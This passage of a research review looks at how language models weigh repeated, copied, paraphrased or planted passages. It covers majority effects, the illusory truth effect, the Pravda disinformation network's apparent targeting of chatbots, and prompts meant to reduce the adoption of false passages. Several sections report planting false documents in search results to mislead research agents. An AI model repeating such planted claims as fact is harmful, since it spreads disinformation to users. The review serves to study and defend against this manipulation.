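| Weakly towards the passage's answer | 25.6% | Passage | Stored | Passage |
| Strongly towards the passage's answer | 9.0% | Passage | Passage | Passage |

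An extra supporting passage changes more answers here only because more questions are just short of the point where the model switches answers. Measuring the model's log-odds for each question would test this explanation.

The added passages also differed in origin. Xie and colleagues used human-written text for the true answer, mostly from Wikipedia for PopQA, and had ChatGPT write more passages to balance the numbers. When GPT-4's stored answer was right, the extra supporting passage could therefore be an encyclopedia text, while the extra contradicting passage was again made up by ChatGPT. A reader might reasonably give the encyclopedia text more weight.

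This may also be why seven of the eight models kept more of their stored answers on PopQA when each side had two passages instead of one. ChatGPT's ratio rose from 43.0% to 63.3%. The researchers interpret the increase as growing confirmation bias, but better supporting passages could have the same effect. On StrategyQA, GPT-4's ratio barely changed, from 72.8% to 72.9%.

### Larger sets and newer models

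Llama 2 7B leaned towards the answer that appeared more often in the passages it was given, a tendency that Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) called "majority rule" in *Tug-of-War Between Knowledge*. They gave the model sets of 5, 10 or 20 passages for questions from Natural Questions, and varied the ratio of truthful to misleading passages from 2:0 through 2:2 to 0:2. Larger sets didn't necessarily improve its answers, which they attribute to a loss of focus in long prompts.

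However, when eight models received equal numbers of misleading and truthful passages, the answers of five overlapped more with the misleading ones. ChatGPT wrote the misleading passages, while the truthful ones came from Wikipedia, so the misleading passages may have addressed the questions more directly.

Following the majority can be a mistake even when every passage is true. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3.3 70B on 200 questions with two correct answers. For example, a question about when Michael Jordan was born could refer to the basketball player or to a professor of the same name. One answer always had one supporting document, while the other had one to three. As the imbalance grew, the model's score fell by up to 8%. The researchers attribute the drop to the model leaving out the answer with less support.

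They also took 200 questions, each with two correct answers and one document supporting each answer, and added up to three documents that supported the same false answer. The score then fell by 46%. A response passed only if it gave both correct answers and no false one, so a model that listed all three would fail even though it hadn't replaced a correct answer with the false one.

*Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) reports that the accuracy of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 fell steadily as the share of misleading text rose. But the models also abandoned many correct stored answers when all the documents were clean. GPT-4o did so in 37.8% of cases with clean documents and 56.8% with only misleading ones. For Llama 3.1, the figures were 41.7% and 56.3%. Replacing every clean document with a misleading one therefore raised the rate by 19 percentage points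 for GPT-4o and about 15 for Llama 3.1.

Adding more false documents after the first had little effect on "deep research" agents, which search repeatedly and then write a long report. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, planted false documents among the search results for 100 research tasks. They tested two open-source systems, each with three language models, and Google's Gemini Deep Research. They counted only reports that endorsed the false conclusion as their own. No reports did so without planted documents, but on average 54.7% did with one, 61.0% with three and 58.3% with five.

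One possible reason is that no other search result contradicted the planted claim. Some of the false conclusions were about methods or events that don't exist, which accurate pages would hardly mention. A single planted document then provides all the evidence on the point, and adding more can't increase the share of evidence that supports the claim.

### Number, share and length

Adding a passage that supports one answer increases the number of passages for that answer, their share of all the passages and the amount of text in its favour. Most of the experiments above change all three together.

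Models largely ignore irrelevant passages, so they don't seem to judge an answer by its share of all the passages in the prompt. Xie and colleagues added three passages on other subjects to one supporting and one contradicting passage, so only one passage in five supported each of the two answers. ChatGPT still gave one of those two answers 94.4% of the time. Llama 2 7B did so 86.7% of the time and gave an irrelevant answer 13.1% of the time, up from 2.6% with one irrelevant passage.

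In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) tested whether the number of records affects a model's answer when the total length of the text stays the same. They presented 160 words from a single document either as one record or as four records of 40 words each. They tested four small open models on two sets of contested claims and questions, one of which was ConflictingQA. Splitting the text into four records raised the probability of the answer it supported, relative to the opposite answer, by 10.3 to 32.7 percentage points.

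Extending a single record from 40 words to 160 also raised the same probability, by 2.9 to 29.8 points. In seven of the eight combinations of model and question set, dividing the text had a larger effect than extending it.

Four records also need more headers and labels than one, and this extra formatting could draw a model's attention. In a stricter test, Liu and colleagues gave both versions six labelled slots and the same number of tokens, and put the words in one slot or four. The effect was still positive in all 16 comparisons but fell to between 0.6 and 13.3 points, so much of the original effect may have come from the extra formatting.

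The effect also varies with the material. With invented product descriptions, dividing text from a single marketing campaign into separate records made Mistral-7B 4.4 points less likely to choose the advertised product. In another version, the four parts reported separate findings. With Qwen3-8B, presenting them as four records instead of one helped the product by 41.4 points when the evidence was in one order and hurt it by 49.9 points when the order was reversed. Counting records can't explain this reversal.

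*Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the effects of number and share in a different task, in which models choose between two groups based on positive and negative records. In one case, the larger group had 16 positive records and 8 negative ones, and the smaller group had 9 and 4. The smaller group had a higher share of positive records (69% against 67%), but models chose it significantly less than half the time in seven of eight settings. When the groups were the same size, models favoured the one with the higher share in seven of eight settings, so they can evidently use proportions. A difference of two or three percentage points in such small samples is weak evidence, so preferring the larger group needn't be a serious error.

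None of these experiments compares two passages against one with four against two, which would be a clearer test of whether models follow the share of passages supporting an answer. The majority's share is the same in both cases, but its margin doubles. If all the passages were independent and equally reliable, a Bayesian reader would be more confident in the majority's answer with four against two, while a model that follows the share would not.

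### One good source against several poor ones

In *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), every model favored two matching tables from different social media sources over a conflicting table from a government source, although the models otherwise preferred government sources. This could be rational if the social media sources were reliable enough. If the government table had a 95% chance of being right, two independent sources that were as accurate as each other would outweigh it only if each was right more than 81% of the time.

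The models had to judge for themselves how reliable such sources were. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, instead stated each source's track record. In their fictional scenarios, two sources disagreed about a fact such as an object's location. One source had been right in seven of eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight. The researchers then swapped the two records and left everything else the same.

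If a reader treats these records as the sources' true accuracy, the source with four correct reports out of eight is no better than chance and should get no weight. A reader who always chooses the more probable answer should therefore follow the better source and switch answers after the exchange, a change of 100 percentage points. The table gives the results for six of the 13 models and how often each named the better source when asked directly.

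| Model | Named the better source | Change after exchanging the records |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0% | 100.0 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100.0% | 88.3 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100.0% | 73.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 6.3 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 points |

A model can evidently recognise a reliable source without relying on it. GPT-5.4 always identified the better source but hardly used that information, even though its choices changed by 75.0 points depending on whether two agreeing reports came from separate observations. The test has only one source on each side, but a model that ignores track records there is unlikely to rely on them when one reliable source contradicts several unreliable ones.

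Counting the answers outside the model doesn't solve this problem. *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) describes a method in which a model answers from each paragraph separately and the most common answer becomes the final one. The method fails when misleading sources outnumber reliable ones, because every paragraph counts equally regardless of its source.

### Majorities of AI agents

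*Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025) introduced BenchForm, which measures conformity in groups of AI agents using 3,299 multiple-choice reasoning questions and five test procedures. A conforming agent responds to other agents' answers, which may come without supporting text.

*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) reports that all 13 models tested changed their recommendations when they could see other agents' current recommendations. The paper compares these changes with those in an earlier experiment, in which people could see how often others had downloaded each song. On a statistical measure of how far choices moved from independent ones, the models moved on average about nine times as far as people under weak social influence and four times as far under strong influence. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed. Models without a separate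 reasoning stage moved 2.4 to 3.2 times as far as reasoning models.

Agents that run on the same model are also likely to share its mistakes, so ten matching answers from them may be little better evidence than one.

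## Copies, paraphrases and the illusory truth effect

Newspapers that print the same agency story agree because their claims have a common origin, and agents that run on the same model agree for much the same reason. To test whether language models treat such agreement as extra evidence, researchers have to separate several kinds of repetition that look alike in search results.

### Four kinds of repetition

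Suppose one web page falsely claims that Lord Byron wrote *Frankenstein*. These invented examples show how the claim could then reappear.

| Kind | Example | New evidence about the author |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated text | A search returns the same page twice | None |
| Repeated content | A second page puts the first page's argument into new words | None |
| Several outlets | Ten newspapers reprint the page under their own names | Little, unless an editor checked the claim |
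| Independent report | A librarian who has never seen the page examines the manuscript and names Byron | A good deal |

The kinds of repetition can overlap, because ten newspapers may reprint a page word for word or each reword it. A Bayesian reader would not change their odds on a claim after seeing a copy that would have appeared whether or not the claim was true.

Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, measured how often news stories are copies. They randomly sampled 200,000 English articles published by 6,877 outlets between 2017 and 2019, and broke the start of each article into overlapping runs of five words. They linked two articles from different outlets if the runs they shared made up at least about 60% of all the runs in either. They found a near-copy at another outlet for 18.9% of the articles. The true share is probably higher, because the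 sample held only about 28% of the full collection and many copies would have been in the rest.

To see why the articles matched, the researchers labelled 150 of the linked pairs with the help of an AI assistant. In 52 pairs, both outlets had used the same news agency story. Another 40 came from newspapers with the same owner, 22 from licensed content such as columns, 8 from the same press release and one from a site that republishes other outlets' articles. The remaining 27 were errors in which the software had matched boilerplate such as login notices. Removing the boilerplate hardly changed the overall figure.

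Different wording is a poor sign of independence. When three language models each reworded 200 articles, the software linked none of the reworded versions to their originals. Human journalists also rewrite material they receive. Two of the researchers separately labelled 250 pairs of articles that seemed to cover the same event in different words. They agreed on 225 pairs, of which 100 were independent reports and 63 came from the same source. The other 62 covered different events or were unclear. A search system that removed only near-identical pages would therefore still return many reworded copies.

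### Repeated text against a more trusted source

Models in *Whose Facts Win?* favoured two social media users' matching tables over one government table. The researchers tested the second user and the repeated table separately to find out which was responsible.

They used invented people, buildings, companies and the like, about which no model could have stored an answer. Each of the 7,440 conflicts consisted of two tables that described the same thing but differed in one detail, such as a date of birth. The 13 models, all open, came from the Qwen 2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families and had 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each model had to answer A or B, and the researchers recorded the probability it gave to each letter, with the tables in both orders. They measured the influence of the sources as

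source preference = P(A | tables with sources) − P(A | tables without sources).

If a model gave answer A a probability of 50% when the tables named no sources, and 60% when they named a ministry and a social media user, its preference for the ministry would be 10 percentage points.

The models ranked government sources first, newspapers second, and private individuals and social media users last. Eleven of the 13 preferred both government sources and newspapers to either kind of individual. They also tended to favour newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. A person's academic title, age or gender made little difference.

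The researchers then set a government table against a social media table in three ways. The results table gives the average change in preference compared with one user's table shown once.

| Social media side | Users named | Times their table appears | Change in preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two users, each with a table | 2 | 2 | 33.9 points |
| One user, with the same table shown twice | 1 | 2 | 30.0 points |
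| Two users named above a single table | 2 | 1 | 6.2 points |

Showing the table a second time had a far larger effect than naming a second user. The extra user made a difference of about 6 points when the table appeared once and about 4 when it appeared twice, while the extra table made a difference of about 28 to 30 points. These differences are rough because they were calculated from averages of absolute changes. All 13 models switched to the social media answer when its table appeared twice, even when it was attributed to only one user. The models kept the government's answer when two users shared one table.

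This is nearly the reverse of what a Bayesian reader would do. Showing the same user's table twice adds no information, whereas a second user may know something the first doesn't. A shift of 30 percentage points from an even split would multiply the odds of the repeated answer by four, as much as an independent source with 80% accuracy should. The models' response to two agreeing users therefore can't count as good judgement about majorities, since they responded almost the same way when there was no majority of sources.

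Most models also preferred a repeated table with no source to a single table with a named source, although they had preferred the table with the named source when each appeared once. Repetition had a larger effect when neither table had a source, so the named source still had some influence.

The experiment shows that repetition can affect which of two claims a model chooses when it has no knowledge of its own. It doesn't show that repetition would override an answer the model has learned firmly. The two dates were invented and equally plausible, so the models had little basis for a choice, and cues such as repetition matter most in that situation. The models also answered with a single letter and no reasoning.

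### Paraphrases against distinct documents

Software can easily remove a word-for-word copy of a table, but not a paraphrase. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) compared paraphrases with separate documents using GroupQA, a collection of 1,635 yes-or-no questions on which web pages disagree, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory. GPT-4o wrote the questions, and Google searches supplied 15,058 documents, about nine for each question. Two other models judged which answer each document supported.

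For 200 randomly chosen questions, Naphade recorded a model's unaided answer, then added up to ten documents that opposed it. In one condition, the documents came from different web pages. In the other, a version of GPT-4o wrote them all by paraphrasing a single page. The table shows how often the answer flipped and the average number of documents needed to flip it.

| Model | Flipped: distinct documents | Flipped: paraphrases | Documents needed: distinct | Documents needed: paraphrases |
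|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% | 1.52 | 2.01 |
| Gemini-2.5-FL (probably Flash-Lite) | 63.7% | 75.6% | 1.44 | 2.24 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.9% | 69.8% | 1.27 | 1.67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% | 1.34 | 1.95 |

Paraphrases of one page flipped more answers than separate pages did in all four models. Naphade concludes that models mistake repetition for consensus. The results show that repeatedly rewording one document can be very effective at changing answers, but paraphrases might have outperformed separate pages for several other reasons.

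The difference may partly reflect the number of documents. The questions have fewer than five documents on each side on average, whereas GPT-4o can write any number of paraphrases, so the paraphrased sets may often have been larger. The separate pages also varied in quality, with three quarters of all the documents rated weak by the judges, and adding a weak page to a good one may help less than restating the good one. The paraphrases were also written by a language model, and *Blinded by Generated Contexts* found in 2024 that models tend to favour such text over retrieved text. With about 200 questions, gaps of six or seven points like those for Qwen and Llama could also be partly chance, although all four models differed in the same direction.

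It seemed to take fewer distinct documents than paraphrases to change a model's answer. The averages in the table aren't enough to show this, because they cover only the questions on which the model changed its answer. If paraphrases also changed some answers that distinct documents couldn't, those harder cases would raise the paraphrase average. Llama 3.1 70B's results at each number of documents are more direct evidence. Distinct documents changed more answers when there were only one or two, but paraphrases overtook them as the number increased. However, a single document can't be repetitive, so any advantage with one document must have another cause, such as a paraphrase being less convincing than its original.

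Repetition had less effect when the model began with one document on each side. Answers flipped less often overall, and additional paraphrases lost their influence faster than additional distinct documents did. But only Llama 3.1 70B showed this consistently, and paraphrases remained stronger for smaller models in some cases. All the models were also less likely to change their answer if the document that agreed with it came first in the opening pair, with a difference of 3.5% for Llama 3.1 70B.

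A model's own account of what influenced its answer is little help in detecting the effect of copies. Naphade asked Llama 3.1 70B which document would change its answer most if removed, then removed each document in turn to check. The model identified the right document on only 26% of questions.

The paper also claims that larger models respond less to evidence, but its figures for this are inconsistent. It defines a model's "plasticity" as the average size of the change in its probability of answering "Yes" and gives 0.0074 for Llama 3.1 70B. The curve it fits to models of different sizes predicts about 0.12 for a model that large. The lower figure is close to the change in the model's average probability, in which increases and decreases cancel out, so it may not measure plasticity as defined.

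### Whether models count copies as confirmations

GroupQA does not identify each document's publisher. To test whether the apparent number of publishers matters, Metales and colleagues asked four models to judge claims about invented people, such as where someone was born, as True or False. The models saw either no report or a set of one-sentence reports attributed to invented outlets. Half the claims were false in the researchers' invented world, but the models could not tell which half from the reports. The table shows the percentage of 80 false claims that each model accepted.

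| Model | One report | Three copies, three outlets | Three copies, one outlet | Ten copies, ten outlets | Three wordings, three outlets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6 | 71 | 0 | 44 | 34 |
| phi4 (14B) | 21 | 90 | 62 | 50 | 97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64 | 76 | 61 | 85 | 100 |

Without a report, no model accepted more than 1% of the claims. The models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates as false ones, as expected when a model has only the reports to go on. Accepting a claim isn't necessarily a mistake here, because people often believe a single news report about a stranger. The informative comparison is between one report and several copies of it.

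Copies worked as confirmations for the two smaller models. Going from one report to three copies made phi4 accept 55 more of the 80 false claims and reject none that it had accepted before. Gemini 2.5 Flash already accepted almost everything after one report, which left little room for an increase. Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance rate rose from 64% to 76%, but the increase wasn't statistically significant because the model newly accepted 22 claims and stopped accepting 12 others.

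When the researchers allowed "Unsure" as an answer, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 11% of the false claims after one report and 59% after three copies. The True-or-False version hid much of this change because the model had to choose even when it would otherwise have answered "Unsure". phi4 also moved from "Unsure" to "True", and its acceptance rose from 33% to 96%.

Rewording removed any resistance from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which accepted all 80 false claims when three outlets stated them in different words, with or without the "Unsure" option. Different wording is only weak evidence that reporters worked separately, as the news articles show. Llama 3.2, by contrast, accepted identical copies twice as often as reworded ones.

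The results for a single outlet are hard to reconcile with *Whose Facts Win?*, where showing one user's table twice was nearly as effective, on average across the 13 models, as showing two users' tables. Those models included Llama 3.2 3B, but here a compressed version of it accepted none of the false claims when all three copies came from one outlet. The tasks may explain the difference. A model choosing between two rival tables has to pick one, so repetition can affect its choice, but a model judging a single claim can reject it. Repetition within one outlet did raise phi4's acceptance, from 21% to 62%, and spreading the copies over three outlets raised it to 90%.

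Llama 3.2 and phi4 both accepted fewer claims with ten copies of a report than with three, which wouldn't happen if they simply added up reports. The longer prompt doesn't explain phi4's drop, because it accepted 93% of claims when the researchers placed three copies among seven unrelated reports. Some of phi4's answers to the ten-copy prompts broke off before reaching a verdict and counted as rejections, but excluding them raises its acceptance rate only from 50% to 61%.

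Phi4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro unexpectedly accepted fewer claims when the three identical copies carried the names of Reuters, the Associated Press and BBC News instead of invented outlets. Acceptance fell from 90% to 55% for phi4 and from 76% to 50% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers suggest that identical text from three rival organisations may itself look suspicious. The famous names made no significant difference when the wording varied.

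Stored knowledge considerably reduced the acceptance of false claims. When a false claim contradicted a well-known fact, three copies raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance from 6% to 16%, and three wordings raised it to 31%. For genuine updates to known facts, acceptance rose from 6% to 11% with three copies and to 41% with three wordings. The model therefore also rejected most of the true reports that should have changed its answer.

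### Comparison with the human effect

People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have seen or heard it before, even when they have learned nothing new about it. Psychologists first demonstrated this illusory truth effect in 1977 by asking students to rate statements in three sessions two weeks apart. The usual explanation is that a familiar statement is easier to process, and people take this ease as a sign of truth. Both Naphade and *Whose Facts Win?* liken their repetition results to the effect, but a model's preference for a repeated document could have other causes.

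In *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models*, Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues (2023) ran the same experiment on 1,000 people and 1,000 participants simulated by a version of GPT-3. Each participant rated 32 statements, such as "The Slateford Aqueduct has 100 arches", for truth, interest, importance or sentiment (how sad or cheerful the statement was). They then rated a second set of 32, half of them repeated from the first. The model has no memory between prompts, so its second prompt began with a summary of the earlier statements and the ratings it had given them.

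Earlier exposure to a statement raised the truth ratings given by both people and GPT-3. On a scale from 1 to 6, a statement that would otherwise have received a middling rating gained 0.26 points from people and 0.54 from GPT-3. Statements that already seemed true gained less. Exposure didn't significantly raise ratings for interest, importance or sentiment in either group, which suggests that the effect was specific to truth rather than a general liking for familiar things.

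GPT-3's truth ratings, like people's, didn't rise if the first task had also been to rate the statement's truth. For GPT-3, this is likely because its earlier rating was in the prompt and it could give the same one again. People had to rely on memory, so the similar results may have come from different processes.

Results vary among newer models. In *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026) tested four small models on the same 100 statements. They told each model to act as a social media user and showed it five feeds of four posts. One post appeared in every feed, and the others appeared only once. The model could comment on a post, share it or ignore it. It then rated the repeated post and three new statements on a scale from 1 to 7. The table shows how much higher or lower the models rated repeated statements than new ones.

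| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.26 | −0.08 |

All the differences are statistically significant except GPT-5-nano's for truth and importance. The researchers classify Gemma's pattern as an illusory truth effect because its truth ratings rose the most. They attribute Qwen's to mere exposure, a general tendency to rate familiar things more highly, because its importance ratings rose more than its truth ratings. Llama had a very small truth effect while its other ratings fell, and GPT-5-nano had no truth effect.

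Gemma's response to repetition only partly resembles the illusory truth effect in people. Repetition raised only truth ratings among people in the 2023 experiment, but in Gemma it also raised ratings for importance and sentiment by more than half a point. The models' own reactions to posts may also have contributed to the higher ratings. If a model had shared or praised a post in an earlier feed, that reaction was still in the conversation when it rated the statement, and a high rating would be consistent with it. The surrounding posts also affected ratings, with differences between feeds accounting for about a quarter of the variation, as much as differences between statements.

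The three open models in this study were also tested in the experiments with repeated tables. All three favoured the answer in the repeated table, yet Llama 3.1 8B's truth ratings barely rose after it had seen a post five times. A preference for repeated text when choosing between conflicting answers therefore doesn't imply an illusory truth effect, and that term is better kept for experiments that measure how true a statement seems. Even in those experiments the analogy with people is limited, because people can no longer see the earlier presentation when they meet the statement again, sometimes weeks later, whereas the models could still read it.

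### The Pravda network

The Pravda network, a group of Russian websites, is a real case of one claim appearing under many names. It launched in 2022, is unrelated to the older site Pravda.ru, and republishes material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers. By early 2025 it had about 150 websites in dozens of languages, many with names that suggest a local or specialised news service. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimated that the network published 3.6 million articles a year. Few people read the sites, and one of those in English averaged 955 visitors a month. Researchers who follow the network suspect that it aims its articles mainly at search engines and AI models, a tactic they call "LLM grooming".

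The best-known evidence that such material reaches chatbots is *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. It asked about each claim in three ways: neutrally, as if the claim were true, and in the role of someone trying to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 33.6% repeated the false claim, 48.2% refuted it and 18.2% did neither. When asked why Ukraine's president had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social media platform, six of the ten chatbots answered as if the ban were real, although he had never banned it. One cited three articles from the network.

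The 33.6% doesn't measure the network's influence, because the same claims also circulated on the sites the network took them from. Only 56 of the 450 answers linked to one of the network's false stories, and some of those 56 refuted the claim. Two thirds of the prompts either assumed that the claim was true or asked for misinformation. NewsGuard also counted an answer as repeating a claim even if it included a warning to be cautious.

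Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, repeated the test with different prompts and reached a different conclusion. They put 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Britain and Switzerland, several times each, and collected 416 answers. Only 21 (5%) supported a false claim. The chatbots cited the network in 34 answers (8%) and used it to support a false claim in just four of those.

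All 34 citations came in response to narrow questions. NewsGuard's own prompts produced 14, and prompts about obscure details in the network's stories produced the other 20. Three prompts about widely debunked claims produced none. The researchers conclude that chatbots cite the network mainly in data voids, which are topics on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. They attribute the citations to these gaps and find little evidence of successful manipulation.

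The two explanations are compatible, as Alyukov and colleagues partly acknowledge. A campaign could fill a gap deliberately, and a story about an invented event creates its own gap, because reliable outlets have no reason to report on it. The researchers doubt that the network targets gaps, since it also republishes material on well-covered topics. But an operation that copies everything would fill gaps even without targeting them.

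Neither study tested whether more copies of a claim made the chatbots more likely to believe it. The experiments with planted documents suggest that the number of copies may matter little once a search has found a false page. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, one false document misled research agents nearly as often as five did. Millions of copies could still have an effect, but more by raising the chance that a search returns at least one of them than by persuading the model.

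Newer audits show that the problem persists. Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez (2026), in *Claude’s Foreign-Influence Problem*, put the network at nearly 300 active sites and counted 6.3 million articles repeating 115 false claims in 2025. In April 2026, they tested the free version of Claude on ten pro-Kremlin claims. It repeated the claim in three of 20 answers to prompts typical of ordinary users. One of those three answers affirmed the claim that 450 Ukrainians were dying every month while trying to cross the Tisza river into Hungary. Eleven of the network's sites had carried this claim, which came from a single influence operation that impersonates credible sources.

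NewsGuard describes the 15% rate as a sharp increase on earlier audits. The rate comes from 3 of 20 answers, and that sample is too small to establish a sharp increase, because the result is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 5% and 36%.

The rates are much higher when every question concerns a data void. In *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets hardly cover. Each model gave 128 answers about contested or false claims and repeated the claim in about 70% of them. Many of these answers attributed the claim to its source or questioned it. Mistral presented the claim as true in 48% of the answers that repeated it (about a third of all its answers), and Claude did so in 28% (about a fifth). The study had no comparison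 group of well-covered topics, so it can't show how much the lack of other sources contributed.

One question was whether Russia had taken control of Volnoye, a village in Ukraine. Mistral's eight answers ranged from saying there was no evidence to stating the capture as fact. Claude repeated the claim but attributed it to Russia's defence ministry. It added that every report it had found came from Russian state media citing that ministry, and it could find no independent confirmation.

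## Whether training, instructions and filtering reduce unwarranted adoption

Language models tend to follow the text they are given even before developers train them as assistants. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) compares base models, which have only learned to predict text, with instruction-tuned versions of the same models in three families. With short false statements in the prompt, the base models scored between 0.65 and 0.87 on a measure of reliance on the context, compared with 0.22 to 0.37 for the instruction-tuned versions.

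Instruction tuning made these models more resistant to short false statements, even though it trains them to obey. When the false passage was a coherent paragraph, they were barely more resistant than the untuned models. Models seem to learn to follow well-written passages during their original training on text, and to keep doing so after tuning. This is probably because each sentence in a document usually agrees with the sentences before it, so a model that assumes agreement predicts text better.

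Tuning doesn't reliably protect models against short statements either, as Jeripity Venkata's tests with bare false sentences showed.

Ordinary preference training teaches a model to produce the responses that people or other models rate more highly. Its effect on how often models adopt false passages is untested. Developers usually apply it after supervised instruction tuning, so comparing a base model with a finished assistant can't separate the effects of the two. Wangsajaya and colleagues followed models through a preference stage, but they measured which kinds of passage the models favoured, not how often the models adopted false ones.

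*Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) shows that preference training can have a large effect when it aims to make instruction-tuned models follow passages that contradict their stored knowledge. It raised context-following by 0.36 to 0.60 across five models, while supervised training on similar conflicts raised it by only 0.044. Training a model to follow its documents more faithfully would presumably also make it more likely to adopt false ones.

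### Telling a model to check the passage

In November 2026, Lai and Huang found that prompting a model to verify a passage before using it could make matters worse. In their baseline prompt, they warned the model that the passage might be wrong and asked for the answer it believed correct. In their Verify prompt, they told the model to check that the passage contained enough evidence, was relevant and didn't contradict itself, and then to use the passage as "the primary basis" for its answer. The model could use its own knowledge only to detect obvious contradictions or unsupported claims, and had to abstain if the passage failed the check.

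A third prompt warned that the passage might be deliberately misleading and told the model to trust its own knowledge over the passage when they conflicted. The table gives percentages for 1,827 questions about events before the models' training cutoffs. The figures for the warning prompt combine separate results for questions each model could and could not answer unaided.

| Model | False answers adopted: baseline | False answers adopted: Verify | False answers adopted: warning | Correct with a true passage: baseline | Correct with a true passage: Verify |
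|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7 | 74.8 | 22.0 | 92.3 | 62.5 |
| o4-mini | 33.9 | 87.0 | 25.2 | 85.8 | 64.2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82.1 | 91.6 | 66.0 | 84.2 | 65.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8 | 86.8 | 64.1 | 82.9 | 65.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 79.9 | 86.8 | 52.7 | 77.4 | 55.9 |

The Verify prompt made all five models worse with both kinds of passage. With false passages, GPT-5.1 newly adopted 599 answers, including 552 in cases it had answered correctly under the baseline prompt. With true passages, it lost 550 correct answers, nearly all because it now abstained. o4-mini made both errors on a question about which caucus two members of Congress had tried to form in April 2021. It adopted an invented name from the false passage but declined to answer when the true passage named the America First Caucus.

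Lai and Huang attribute the rise in adoption to the prompt's combination of a check with a rule about which source to prefer. A fluent false passage can be relevant, sufficient and consistent, so it passes the check, and the rule then gives it priority over the model's correct answer. A plausible explanation for the abstentions is that the Verify prompt told the model to abstain when it found a passage inadequate, even if the passage was true, while the baseline prompt let it answer from memory.

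Another prompt gave the passage priority without asking for a check, to separate the effects of the two instructions. On 902 questions about more recent events, this prompt raised adoption above the baseline in all five models, from 82.3% to 97.3% for o4-mini and from 90.7% to 96.7% for Llama 4 Maverick. The Verify prompt lowered adoption to 95.6% for o4-mini and 79.2% for Llama 4 Maverick. The check therefore seems to reduce adoption somewhat, while the priority rule increases it.

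This comparison supports their account but doesn't fully establish it. The models knew few answers about the recent events, whereas the large increases in the table came mostly from cases where the model gave up a correct answer. The prompts also differed in wording. Two other checking prompts let o4-mini fall back on its own knowledge if the passage seemed unreliable, yet its adoption still rose to 89.5% and 93.0%. For this model, asking for a check may be harmful even when the prompt doesn't tell it to always prefer the passage.

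The warning prompt worked much better. It restored 546 of the 552 correct answers that GPT-5.1 had lost to false passages under Verify, and changed accuracy with true passages by less than one percentage point in every model. This average accuracy doesn't separate out questions on which a model held a firm but wrong answer, where a rule to trust its own knowledge should reduce accuracy the most. The warning helped o4-mini less on the more recent events, because a model can't use knowledge it doesn't have to reject a false passage. There, it lowered adoption only from 82.3% to 75.2% and reduced accuracy with true passages by 2.5 points.

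### Telling a model about shared sources

In *Whose Facts Win?*, the researchers told models to assess the credibility of sources and not to let simple repetition influence their choice. This weakened the effect of repeated tables but usually didn't restore the models' original preference for the more trusted source.

Metales and colleagues added a note to three copied reports, telling models that all three reprinted one wire story and were one source. In another version, they replaced the note with a table listing the same original story beside each outlet. The results below are the percentages of false claims about invented people that each model accepted.

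| Model | One report | Three copies | Three copies with note | Three copies with source table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6 | 71 | 74 | 42 |
| phi4 (14B) | 21 | 90 | 82 | 88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93 | 100 | 79 | 49 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64 | 76 | 0 | 1 |

The note had no significant effect on the two smaller models. Gemini 2.5 Pro responded too strongly. Its acceptance rate should have returned to about 64% if it had counted the three copies as one report, but it accepted no claims, true or false. It apparently treated the note as a reason to distrust the story, so a mistaken note could make it reject accurate news. When the researchers labelled three differently worded reports as rewrites of one story, Gemini's acceptance of false claims fell from 100% to 36%.

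Even an accurate instruction to count each source once can be wrong, because several reports from one source may contain more information than a single report. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) calculated how much more in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*. They created 2,976 puzzles about a hidden fact with two possible values. Two sources each made three reports, and every report had a 65% chance of being right.

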